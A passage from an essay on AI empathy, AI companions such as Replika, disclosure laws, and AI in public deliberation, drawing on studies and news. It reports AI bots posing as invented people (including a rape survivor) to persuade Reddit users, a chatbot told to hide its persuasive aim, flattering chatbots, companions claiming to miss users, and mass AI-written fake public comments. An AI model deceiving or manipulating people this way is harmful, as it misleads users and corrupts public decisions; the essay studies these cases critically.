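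Thornton's other comparison is with placebos, treatments that help because patients expect them to. A doctor who secretly prescribes sugar pills may relieve real pain, and many people would still think the doctor did wrong. He suggests that empathic AI might likewise do clear good without that being enough to justify using it. This answers the claim that nothing is missing if a reply comforts people just as well, since a sugar pill may give patients the same relief as a drug even though it contains no drug.

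The comparison with placebos works best when people don't know that an AI is replying. In the experiment with patients' questions, people rated ChatGPT's replies only slightly less empathetic when they were labelled as a chatbot's instead of a physician's, so only that small part of the rating depended on a false belief. Someone who knows that the words come from an AI can still find the advice useful and the description of their feelings accurate, and these are like the active ingredients in a drug. Placebos can also work without deception. In 2010 Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues found that patients with irritable bowel syndrome improved more on pills they knew to be placebos than on no treatment.

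### Ten letters instead of one

In nearly all these experiments, people judged one or two texts at a time. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* shows what this method can miss. The researchers identified ten things people do in comforting messages, such as giving advice, restating the problem and telling a similar story of their own. They then looked at the order in which these appeared in each reply.

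Most LLM replies followed one template. Some opened with "I'm so sorry to hear that". They restated the problem and said that the feelings made sense, then gave advice and information, sometimes after a few words of encouragement. Longer replies then alternated between reassurance and advice. The template fitted 83–90% of the replies from three LLMs, but 40% of those from paid writers with a background in psychology. The researchers had designed it to fit that set of replies, so they tested it again on newer versions of the models. It fitted 60–83% of the newer versions' replies, and only 6% of popular comments on Reddit.

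The LLMs' replies seem closer to a majority vote of the human replies than to an average. The paid writers gave advice in 89% of their replies, and the LLMs did so in 89–99%. The writers mentioned an experience of their own in 17% of their replies, as did 68% of the Reddit comments, but the LLMs never did. The researchers point out that developers may have wanted this, since an LLM that described its own divorce would be deceiving people.

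Suppose ten friends use LLMs to write condolence letters to Ruth, and the template fits those letters about as often as it fits these replies. Six to nine of the letters will then take the same steps in the same order. Ruth might like any one of them but find them depressing by the fifth. If the friends wrote as the Reddit commenters did, probably one letter at most would follow the template.

This is a difference in the texts themselves, so even Wimsatt and Beardsley could accept it, but nobody can see it in a single letter. It supports Goodman's idea that people can learn to notice what they can't see yet. Sears and Weisberg found that people who said they knew a lot about AI were better at picking the human story, while those who said they knew a lot about fiction were not. But the difference is not a permanent reason to prefer human authors, because developers could train LLMs to vary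 their replies, and Anna's friends could ask for something less predictable.

### How to tell a prejudice from a reason

In 2007, the philosopher Miranda Fricker described prejudices as judgments that resist contrary evidence because people are emotionally invested in them. Resistance alone is weak evidence of prejudice, since a well-founded preference also survives attempts to remove it. Three tests used together give better evidence of whether a preference is a prejudice.

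One way to test whether the preference is a prejudice is to tell readers how good the text is, how it was produced and who checked it. If they then stop minding that no human wrote it, their preference came from ignorance.

Another test is whether the preference responds to a real difference that matters for what the reader wants from the text. Brontë's critic would fail this test, because the author's sex made no difference to how well she wrote. Judging quality by effort also fails when the reader can judge the quality directly. The poet Luke Kennard objects in Il Foglio that AI companies built their models on stolen writing and run them in data centres that harm nearby communities. If he is right, these are serious reasons to avoid AI fiction. But they are objections to how companies make AI, and they would disappear if a company paid for the writing it used and ran clean data centres.

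The last test is to imagine that the AI has a mind, and that it notices things, remembers them and means what it writes. A reader who then stops objecting to the AI as author had wanted a mind behind the words. A reader who still objects can ask whether they would also turn down an equally good text by a human stranger. If so, they want a particular person to have written it. If they would accept any human but no AI, they need to explain why being human matters, not just repeat that the author is human.

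A man might refuse to use a boiler manual because an LLM wrote it. He may be afraid that a step is wrong, which is sensible with gas. The manufacturer could address that fear by telling him that an engineer followed every step on the same boiler, and that the company will pay for any damage. If he still insisted on a human author, he couldn't name any difference that would help him light the boiler, and the manual would be no more useful if the LLM had a mind. His preference would then be a prejudice, though a fairly harmless one unless the human manual was worse.

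A novel is a more mixed case. Suppose Ruth stays up until two to finish a novel about a woman nursing her dying brother, and then learns that an LLM wrote it. If she now says that the plot drags, she is judging as Brontë's critic did. But she might say that she had wanted to know how someone else got through such a loss. That is a real disappointment, but a human novelist could have invented everything too, so she should be somewhat disappointed in that case as well. She might be less disappointed with the human novelist, who has probably lost someone or at least feared losing someone. If the LLM had a mind, she might become curious about what it made of grief.

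Ruth is also free to choose her next novel for any reason she likes, since no author is entitled to her time. The judges of a literary prize have less freedom. If the prize is for the most enjoyable book, they have no good reason to mark one down because an AI wrote it. If it is for a writer's achievement, they need to know who did the work.

Ruth's preference for Anna's letter does well on all three tests. It remained when she was already certain that Anna cared, and it is based on something real, the evening Anna spent thinking about her and Daniel. If the LLM had a mind and was truly sorry about Daniel, its letter would be like one from a kind stranger. Ruth might be glad to have it, but she would still want to hear from Anna. She would say the same about a letter from the hired writer, who is as human as Anna.

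It is harder to tell whether the people who waited for a human stranger to read their story, knowing they would get no reply, were prejudiced. If they wanted someone to know what had happened to them, an AI with a mind might have done just as well, but nobody has asked them whether it would.

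## Can an AI companion give what a friend gives?

A stranger who reads someone's story and never replies gives them only a little of what a friend gives. An *AI companion* is an AI system that someone uses for ongoing friendship, romance or emotional support, and it replies at once, at any hour. One such product is Replika. Another, Character.AI, lets people talk to thousands of invented characters.

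Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that friends wish each other well for the other's own sake, and that each knows the other does. He says nobody can be friends with wine, because wishing wine well only means hoping it keeps until one drinks it. Two people who admire each other from a distance aren't yet friends if neither knows how the other feels.

Suppose Ruth can't sleep some months after Daniel's death and starts talking at night to an AI companion called Leo. She could easily come to wish Leo well. To be her friend in Aristotle's sense, Leo would also have to wish her well, and it would have to be possible for life to go well or badly for Leo.

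### What Ruth can and can't do for Leo

Nobody can directly observe whether Leo has goodwill, but some parts of reciprocity are easier to check. You can hurt or help a friend, and a friend can refuse you, remembers you, and chose you.

When Anna breaks her ankle, Ruth can drive her to work, but as far as anyone knows, nothing Ruth does will make Leo's week easier. Yet *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people who depended emotionally on Replika often thought it had needs and feelings they had to look after. Leo might encourage this belief by writing "I missed you", but that sentence is poor evidence that it missed her. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a British experiment in which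 researchers made a model express more or less emotion, and claim more or less experience of life, by changing one number applied to its internal workings.

Anna can also tell Ruth that she is too tired to talk, which is partly why it means something when Anna stays on the phone. AI companions refuse some requests, usually because the developer has ruled out a topic, but they hardly ever refuse to keep someone company. In Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), the psychologist Wang Zhechen calls AI endlessly patient and unfailingly compliant. Users can often get round the refusals that do occur. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI partners, found that users did more to steer their companion's behaviour after a damaging update to the model, and after joining groups where people share advice.

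AI companions do best on memory. Many now keep details between conversations, so Leo can mention Daniel's singing without a reminder. Memory may matter less than one would expect. Kirk and colleagues gave a model access to earlier conversations for some participants but not others, and the access made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. But their participants talked to it for only five to ten minutes a day, and Ruth might care more about Leo's memory after a year.

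Leo didn't choose Ruth, and would have talked to anyone who opened an account. It can't leave her either, although its maker can take it away even if she wants to keep it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that in July 2026 ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew the companions users had created on their Doubao and Qwen apps, shortly before new Chinese rules took effect.

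A friendship can survive without some of these parts. An old friend with dementia may no longer remember Ruth, but she once chose Ruth as a friend, and Ruth can still hurt or comfort her. Leo remembers Ruth but has few of the other parts.

### Danaher's argument from behaviour

In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, the philosopher John Danaher (2019) argues that robots could plausibly be our friends, even of the kind Aristotle ranked highest, in which people value each other's character as well as each other's usefulness or company. Critics say that a robot can only fake the signs of friendship, but Danaher thinks they hold machines to a higher standard than they do people.

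Danaher's argument starts from how people know their human friends. Ruth has never observed Anna's goodwill directly. She infers it from what Anna has said and done over many years. Danaher argues that if consistent behaviour is good enough evidence in Anna's case, it should be good enough for a robot that behaves the same way. He calls this view *ethical behaviourism*. In *Ethical Behaviourism and the Moral Risks of Human-Robot Relationships* (2021), he sums it up by saying that if something looks and behaves like a duck, we ought to treat it as morally equivalent to a duck. Because this is a claim about evidence, Danaher can accept that friends need real goodwill and still hold that behaviour is enough to show it.

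Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, objects that behaviour isn't the only evidence. On the most plausible version of Danaher's view, we infer a friend's goodwill because it best explains what the friend does. But then we should also consider other explanations, including how the robot was designed and what its designers wanted. If Anna rings at a bad hour to ask how Ruth is, the best explanation is that she cares. Leo's kind message, though, can be explained just by the fact that a company trained it to send such messages to its customers.

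Danaher could answer that Anna's parents also trained her to be kind. They did, but by making her care about people. Leo's training explains its messages whether or not it gave Leo any concern for Ruth.

If Ruth learned that a cousin had secretly paid Anna for every visit, she would start to doubt the friendship, even though Anna had behaved exactly as a friend would. A defender of Danaher can reply that Anna's behaviour would eventually differ from a friend's, because a paid visitor stops coming when the money runs out. This is a good reply, but it doesn't support the case for Leo as a friend, because he will stop talking to Ruth when her subscription ends.

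Today's companions also fall short on Danaher's own test. Over ten years Anna has asked Ruth for favours, cancelled on her, lost her temper, and turned up with soup. Leo's behaviour resembles Anna's only in their text messages. Danaher's argument is about what robots could become, and a future machine might behave much more like Anna.

He also claims, more modestly, that robots that aren't friends in the highest sense can still play other parts of a friend's role and support friendships between people. This is much easier to accept, because Leo doesn't have to wish Ruth well to be good company at three in the morning, or to help her work out how to tell Anna that she is still angry about the missed Tuesday.

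### Sympathy that doesn't run out

Ruth might not care whether Leo counts as a friend if talking to it helps. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) sets aside whether an AI can really empathise and asks whether people benefit from feeling that it does. The four researchers had disagreed in the past about the value of human empathy, but they agree that it has limits. People tire of it, avoid it with strangers, and feel it more readily for their own ethnic or religious group. They will even treat others unfairly to help someone they feel sorry for.

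When Inzlicht and colleagues tried ChatGPT with prompts based on classic experiments, it showed none of these faults. These were informal tests of an early chatbot, so they are weak evidence that AI systems are impartial in general. We can be more confident that an AI doesn't tire. Anna may find it hard to listen to the story of Daniel's last night for the tenth time, while Leo's tenth reply will be as patient as its first. Inzlicht and colleagues add that people often tell a computer things they would hide from a person, because they are less afraid of being judged.

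The obvious reply is that sympathy isn't worth much on its own. While Ruth was nursing Daniel, she needed someone to sit with him on a Tuesday more than she needed someone to say how hard it must be. Anna forgot her promise, but she was at least able to make one. An AI agent could have rebooked Ruth's appointment, but it couldn't have sat with Daniel. If people value sympathy partly as a sign of future help, as Perry proposes, they have reason to value it less from something that can't give much help.

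The comfort is still worth something. Ruth would have been glad of calls from a friend in Australia, who couldn't have sat with Daniel either. What Ruth would do without Leo also matters. An hour with Leo replaces an hour alone if everyone she knows is asleep or has stopped listening, but it replaces an hour with Anna if Anna would have answered the phone.

Inzlicht and colleagues worry that people who get used to unlimited sympathy will find human sympathy grudging, which could make loneliness worse. They also worry that a chatbot might sympathise without judgement, for example by supporting someone's wish to exploit people close to them. If Ruth says that Daniel's children never cared about him, Anna can tell her she is being unfair.

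### Who uses companions

Kirk and colleagues asked 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, about their use of AI. In the previous year, 33% had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used one built for companionship.

Teenagers seem to use companions more. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, cite a nationally representative survey from 2025 in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had tried one, and more than half used one at least a few times a month. But they don't all use companions for comfort. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used companions for emotional or mental health support. Xinhua reports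 that in China, more than 20% of minors in a 2025 survey of over 8,500 said they only wanted to chat with AI, not with real people.

Zhang and colleagues asked 331 adults who had kept using chatbots for about a year to describe the relationship in a few keywords. About 42% described a supportive companion, about 41% a tool or assistant, and fewer than 4% a romantic partner.

### Relief after a conversation

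The best-known experiments on loneliness are by De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). In one, people rated their loneliness before and after a single session in which they talked to an AI companion, talked to a person, watched online videos or did nothing. The researchers told another group that the chatbot was human, to isolate the effect of that belief. Another experiment followed people for seven days and compared them with a control group.

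*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching videos did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The main reason seems to be that people felt heard. The relief also appeared in a week-long study, but the review describes it as temporary.

The same review describes a study with a less favourable result. People who texted an AI companion every day became less lonely, but people who texted a randomly assigned fellow participant improved more. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the human pairs had met briefly in person first, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. But the human pairs may also have done better because they got to know each other over weeks of daily texting, an effect that a single session can't show.

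### A month of daily conversations

In a larger experiment, Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

On average, people were slightly less lonely at the end but spent slightly less time with other people. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because every group used it and holidays or the season could have caused the same changes. The differences between groups are better evidence, and they were small. When time spent with ChatGPT was equal, people who spoke to it ended up a little less lonely than those who typed, and people given personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those who chose their own.

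People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the four-week experiment, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. This held even after the researchers accounted for how people had scored at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so someone whose month was going badly may have talked more because of it. They also averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, so the experiment can't show much about people who spend whole evenings with a companion.

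Shi and colleagues used the same 28-day study to look at whom people would rather talk to about personal matters. Daily conversations shifted their preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only if the conversations were personal. That shift could lead people to drop friends, though stating a preference isn't the same as doing so.

The experiment by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to testing companionship. In it, 2,028 adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers gave each person one of five versions of the same model, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was very warm and acted eager for a relationship. A separate group of 1,506 people talked to the AI only once and answered questions again a month later.

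At first people found the warmer versions more engaging than the colder ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had fallen to 4 points. But people grew more attached. Each week they reported more sadness when their conversations ended, especially with the warmer versions, even though they felt less understood. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" something more while "liking" it less, a pattern that researchers also see in addiction, though they stress that severe dependence is rare. People liked the moderately warm versions most and became most attached to them.

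Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks of daily use brought no detectable benefit to people's psychological or social health. That doesn't contradict De Freitas and colleagues, since a conversation can cheer someone up for an evening without making their life less lonely. Kirk and colleagues also didn't specifically recruit lonely adults, and many of their participants weren't very lonely to begin with.

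### A year, and time with other people

Zhang and colleagues followed people for longer but did not run an experiment. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

These links were weak. Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. Each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations of well-being. The path from chatbots through lost company to well-being is therefore

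−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02,

which is about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that lost company mainly explains why heavier users were worse off. Their own figures make this doubtful. After they allowed for time with people, a link of −0.06 remained, more than twice as large. It wasn't statistically significant, but that only means that the study can't tell it from zero.

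The order of events is also uncertain. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, along with that year's chatbot use and well-being. Somebody who fell out with their friends in the spring might be unhappy and talking to a chatbot by the summer, which would fit the pattern. Nearly two-thirds of the original users didn't take part again, mostly because they had left the recruitment website, and the researchers could only partly correct for this.

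There is good evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness for an evening, but little evidence that they reduce it permanently. Suggestive evidence links heavy use to less time with other people. Researchers would need to assign lonely people to a companion or to something else for a year to settle the last two points.

Zhang and colleagues also point out a loss that wouldn't appear in a survey of users. If Ruth spends her evenings with Leo, Anna sees less of her. Anna might be lonely too, but the survey wouldn't include her.

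### What companions have to disclose

A user can be wrong about an AI companion in two ways. He can think he is talking to a person, or he can know it is an AI but wrongly believe that it misses him when he is away. Most laws on companions deal only with the first mistake.

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve American states with such laws in September 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the others take effect in 2027. All twelve require some disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, but they differ on when:

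- In California, a company must give notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the companion was human, under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). It must always tell users it knows to be minors, and by default remind them at least every three hours. A newer statute will replace these rules for minors in July 2027, according to Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*.
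- In New York, a company must tell every user at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and again every three hours if the conversation continues. The notice has to state that the user is not communicating with a human, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025).

Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* that the European Union's disclosure rules for chatbots have applied since 2 August 2026. China's rules on AI companions came into force on 15 July. Xinhua reports that they require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a pop-up message when a user shows signs of dependence. The legal scholar Liu Xiaochun suggested the wording "This is a machine, not a real person."

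New York will also deal with the second mistake, but only for minors. From 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bars companies from giving minors a companion that suggests it is alive, feels human emotions or has a personal relationship with them. An adult can still get a notice that Leo is an AI and, a minute later, a message from Leo saying it was lonely all day.

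Whether that message deceives the adult depends on how he takes it. People cry over characters in television dramas without believing they are real, and Inzlicht and colleagues think a chatbot can move users in a similar way. But a drama ends after an hour, and its characters don't tell the viewer personally that they missed him. Kirk and colleagues found that after four weeks people saw the warmer versions of their model as relatively more like a friend than a tool.

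### What Ruth could still miss

Suppose Ruth knows how Leo works, doesn't believe that it misses her, and likes talking to it anyway. Nobody has deceived her, and no notice could tell her anything new. She can still lack something she would have with a friend.

Better products could supply some of what a friend gives. Leo could remember more, disagree with Ruth when she is unfair, and do more of her paperwork. But Daniel needed her for years and now nobody does, which may be a large part of her loneliness. Even if Leo asked for her advice every night, she would know that nothing depended on her answer. None of the experiments measured whether people felt needed.

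To give Ruth this, a company would have to build a companion that she could really help or hurt, and that stayed because it wanted to, which means it would have to be free to leave. Few customers would pay for a companion that might prefer someone else, and if it could suffer and wanted to leave, the company would have no right to sell it.

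## Should AI systems take part in public discussion?

Ruth and Leo's messages to each other at night affect hardly anyone else, but a public decision affects everyone it covers, including people who never spoke about it. Suppose Ruth's council plans to close a service that sends trained sitters to the homes of seriously ill people so that their carers can go out. A sitter used to come to Daniel on Friday mornings. The council invites written comments and holds a meeting. Together these make up a *deliberative forum*, a place where people exchange reasons to reach a shared view or decision.

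An AI system could have any of three roles in public discussion. As a participant, it would post its own comments. As a ghostwriter, it would turn Ruth's notes into a comment for her to sign. As a mediator, it would read everyone's comments and draft a statement that most commenters might accept.

### What a comment does besides make an argument

Suppose you read in a comment that closing the service would save £60,000 a year, but that the council would have to pay £40,000 a year for each patient whose family could not cope at home. If two families could no longer cope, the council would lose £20,000 a year. Anyone can check the figures, so it hardly matters whether Ruth, a consultant or an LLM did the sum.

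Besides making an argument, Ruth's own comment shows councillors that at least one resident wants to keep the service. She will be affected by the result, since she pays council tax and may need a sitter herself one day. Councillors can also question her, for instance about whether an untrained volunteer would have been enough for Daniel.

All this gives Ruth *standing*, which entitles her to have her view counted and answered in the discussion. An economist abroad who sends in the same calculation doesn't have standing. Councillors should take the calculation seriously, but they shouldn't count the economist among the residents who object. An AI that comments on its own behalf is in a similar position to the economist, however good its argument is.

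Councils often hear from experts whom a decision won't affect, so a lack of standing is no reason to ignore what an AI contributes. But the AI should appear as an adviser, because posing as a resident would mislead the council.

### Bots with invented lives

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers had bots pose as people and post about 1,500 AI-written comments from more than 30 accounts, mostly on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They didn't tell the users or the moderators. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the system drafted sixteen replies to each post, had an LLM pick the best, and published it after a random delay. For some replies, another LLM first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal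 Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for this step, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that the bots' invented identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. Their university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. After the moderators made the experiment public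 in April 2025, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

Some of the objections would apply equally if the researchers had hired actors. The users hadn't agreed to join an experiment, and the moderators, who often help researchers, would have wanted to know first. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test how persuasive its models were, without experimenting on people who hadn't consented.

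Inventing these lives was a further wrong, because a reader who sees "I am a sexual assault survivor" takes what follows as evidence of what a survivor thinks, and no survivor existed. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9% of the bots' comments included a first-person claim of identity and 64.7% appealed to personal experience. Yet the bots relied more on outside sources, relative to experience, than human commenters in the forum did. People there evidently normally use their own experience to persuade each other, so they need to be able to believe what others say about theirs.

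A pseudonym hides only a name, so a real survivor writing under one has still been through what the comment describes and can answer a question about it. One reader of the Retraction Watch article had asked why any of this mattered, since the effect came from the words and everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym anyway.

People can lie about their lives too, but one person can't easily keep up 30 false identities for four months. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, quoted in *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments*, thought the researchers had also wronged the marginalised groups that the bots impersonated. When a real survivor posts there now, some readers may suspect that she is a bot.

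### Why AI labels hardly weaken an argument

A clear label would have ended the deception about who was speaking, but it might not have made the bots less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it.

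On average, the messages moved readers' views by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Readers who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label, a difference that chance could easily produce. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more, so the AI label could still remove almost a third of the effect. But the law wouldn't normally require a label on human writing, so comparing the AI label with no label is more useful in practice. That difference was 0.11 points, and any loss from the AI label was probably less than a fifth of the effect. Older readers, however, reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one.

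Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found much the same in live conversations. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Some saw no label, some saw a prominent AI label, and some saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to argue for the policy and hide that it was trying to persuade. The average shifts in attitude were:

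| What people saw | Shift towards the policy, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

People learned almost nothing new from the AI label, since 98–99% of every group said afterwards that they had been talking to a chatbot. They did learn something from the instructions. A reader can check each fact in an argument but can't easily see which facts the speaker left out. Anyone trying to persuade, whether a chatbot or a human campaigner, has a reason to leave out awkward facts, so it makes sense to give a one-sided list less weight. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so their experiment can't show which mattered most.

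Some explicit warnings work less well. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people, a basic AI label did not detectably change how people saw a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Warnings about the flattery made people trust the chatbot slightly less but had little effect on how far they followed its advice.

These results fit the earlier ones on comfort, where a label lowered ratings of shared feeling more than ratings of understanding. Whether paying college athletes is a good idea doesn't depend on the writer's feelings or history. Gallegos and colleagues think the label had little effect on their messages because the messages relied on evidence and logic, and they expect it to have a larger negative effect when AI writes appeals that are more personal. None of these experiments tested a label on a personal story like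 "My brother had a sitter on Fridays", which an AI label ought to make worthless as evidence.

Labels are therefore useful even though they don't make a message less persuasive. If an LLM points out the £20,000 loss, councillors should find the point just as convincing with a label as without, but they need the label to know that they haven't heard from another resident.

### LessWrong's rules for ghostwriting

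A label is harder to design when a person and an LLM write something together. LessWrong, the forum where TsviBT published the essay on testimony, has changed its rules on such writing more than once. In March 2025 its moderators told authors who wrote with AI to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, include nothing they hadn't verified, avoid the typical style of an AI assistant, and vouch for the result.

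At that rate, a post of 1,000 words needs 20 minutes. Reading it once takes about four, which leaves 16 for checking and editing. If the post makes 40 factual claims, the author has 24 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to verify it. But 20 minutes is still little to ask of an author if 500 people will together spend about 33 hours reading the post.

Nobody could see how long an author had spent on a text, so the moderators relied mainly on the ban on AI style. They later admitted that it amounted to a ban on LLM writing, which they enforced fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against established ones.

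In March 2026, LessWrong replaced this rule with one that requires authors to put "LLM output" in a block that names the model. The term covers text that an LLM wrote, even if a person then edited it, and text that a person wrote and an LLM substantially revised. It doesn't cover text that an LLM lightly edited, or text that an author wrote alone after doing research with an LLM. Software rejects posts that seem to contain too much unlabelled LLM text.

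The moderator who announced the change said the reason was testimony, and cited TsviBT. A reader may ask why the author is so confident of a claim, and the author may then reread the sentence, remember that an LLM wrote it, and realize they aren't confident of it at all.

Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, objected that the rule treated very different kinds of help alike. He often dictates a full draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. As he read the rule, he would have had to label several of his most popular posts, and readers would have taken the label as a sign to skip them. He suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a post as much as if they had written it themselves. Another author was two-thirds of the way through a long series written in a similar way.

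The moderators answered that they hadn't had dictation in mind and that light editing of a transcript needed no label. They also said Nanda's posts looked fine to them and their detection software had scored all four at zero. But one moderator rejected the declaration because they had been surprised by how badly people judge whether they stand behind LLM text. Even experienced users made this mistake too often. Authors who were sure of a heavily edited post could ask the moderators to check it before publication.

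That is a sensible answer to people who overestimate how well they know their own posts, but a detector can't settle the question because it looks for wording typical of LLMs. An author can fully endorse such wording or fail to understand a sentence without it. Another user pointed out that when a person and an AI write something good together, it rarely divides into human and AI blocks.

One moderator partly disagreed with the official reason. This moderator worried less about false statements beginning with "I" than about the loss of an implicit promise that the author finds each sentence interesting enough to add to the conversation. Without that promise, a post full of true sentences can still annoy its readers, because nobody decided that those sentences were worth 33 hours of other people's time.

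The 2025 rules normally required a human to work on an AI agent's post and vouch for it. But an agent could post alone if it had information that wasn't widely known and had carefully concluded that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. This exception makes sense if the agent is something like a witness, because readers could get an ordinary argument from their own chatbot, but not a report of something only this agent had come across.

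### Labels that the author doesn't choose

The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, first relied on authors to disclose their use of AI. Some who had only used it for research added needless warnings, while others posted low-effort AI text and said they had edited it substantially and endorsed it. Since 3 July 2026, the site has scored each new post with a detector called Pangram and labelled those above certain thresholds as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text go unlabelled, and authors can dispute a label.

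Before the change, two readers argued about whether the wording was the right thing to label. One thought that labelling it missed the worst uses of AI, because people can restate an AI's bad research in their own words, and penalised careful authors who went through many drafts with an AI. The other replied that votes could deal with bad research. This reader wanted contact with other people's minds and claimed "the right to know who I'm interacting with".

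The EA Forum's label for LLM-written text works fairly well for readers who care who chose the words, but it doesn't show other readers whether anyone checked the claims. A nurse who has an LLM redraft her own observations in better English, which the site allows, may get the same label as someone who typed a single line and posted whatever came back. A sentence from the nurse about what she saw herself would help readers more than the label does.

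### People with no time to write

The carers who most need the sitters may be the least able to defend them. Suppose a man nurses his wife day and night and has ten minutes to comment before she wakes. He tells an LLM that he shops and sleeps on Friday mornings, when the sitter comes, and that he can't go on without this help. He reads the draft, corrects the name of the service and sends it. The comment still shows that a resident affected by the decision holds this view, and he can answer questions about it. He has also done most of what endorsement requires, because he supplied the facts and read the draft.

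Ministers already have speechwriters, and companies pay lawyers and lobbyists to draft their submissions. If the council banned AI ghostwriting but allowed human ghostwriting, it would leave help with writing to those who can pay for it.

On LessWrong, one user who relied on Claude to turn their thoughts into "normal speak" compared two comments they had posted in the same discussion. The comment written with Claude had 13 upvotes, and the comment written without it had one. A moderator thought the unaided comment was better. Two comments are weak evidence, since they may have made different points, but the user had reason to think more people would listen if Claude helped.

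This help risks changing what people mean. If the man says "I can't do it without Fridays" and the LLM writes that closure "would present significant challenges", he has lost his strongest point, and he may be too tired to notice. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest that AI could instead coach participants, for example by asking questions that help them say what they think. An LLM could ask the man what he does with the time, then put his answers in order without changing his words. Tessler and colleagues also warn that one-to-one coaching builds rapport, which brings a risk of manipulation.

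### When extra comments cost nothing

If an LLM can write one man's comment in a minute, it can also write a thousand comments for people who don't exist. Hedrih (2026) notes in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that a small group can now create a false impression of widespread public support.

Officials can learn something from the number of comments only if it depends on how many people hold a view. Suppose a council knows from earlier consultations that about one opponent in 200 writes in. If n letters arrive and a share r of opponents write, the estimated number of opponents is

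N = n / r,

so 150 letters suggest 150 × 200 = 30,000 opponents. Once a single person can send 150 different letters in an evening, the same pile could come from 30,000 opponents or from one.

People were faking public comments on a large scale before ChatGPT. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission got more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had sent more than 8.5 million, many of them in the names of real people who hadn't agreed, and a 19-year-old student who opposed the repeal had sent 7.7 million under invented names.

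Officials can often spot such campaigns because the comments repeat the same sentences, but LLMs remove this clue. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a plan to change Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. His comments made up more than half of all those on the plan, and people who tried to tell them from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew the comments.

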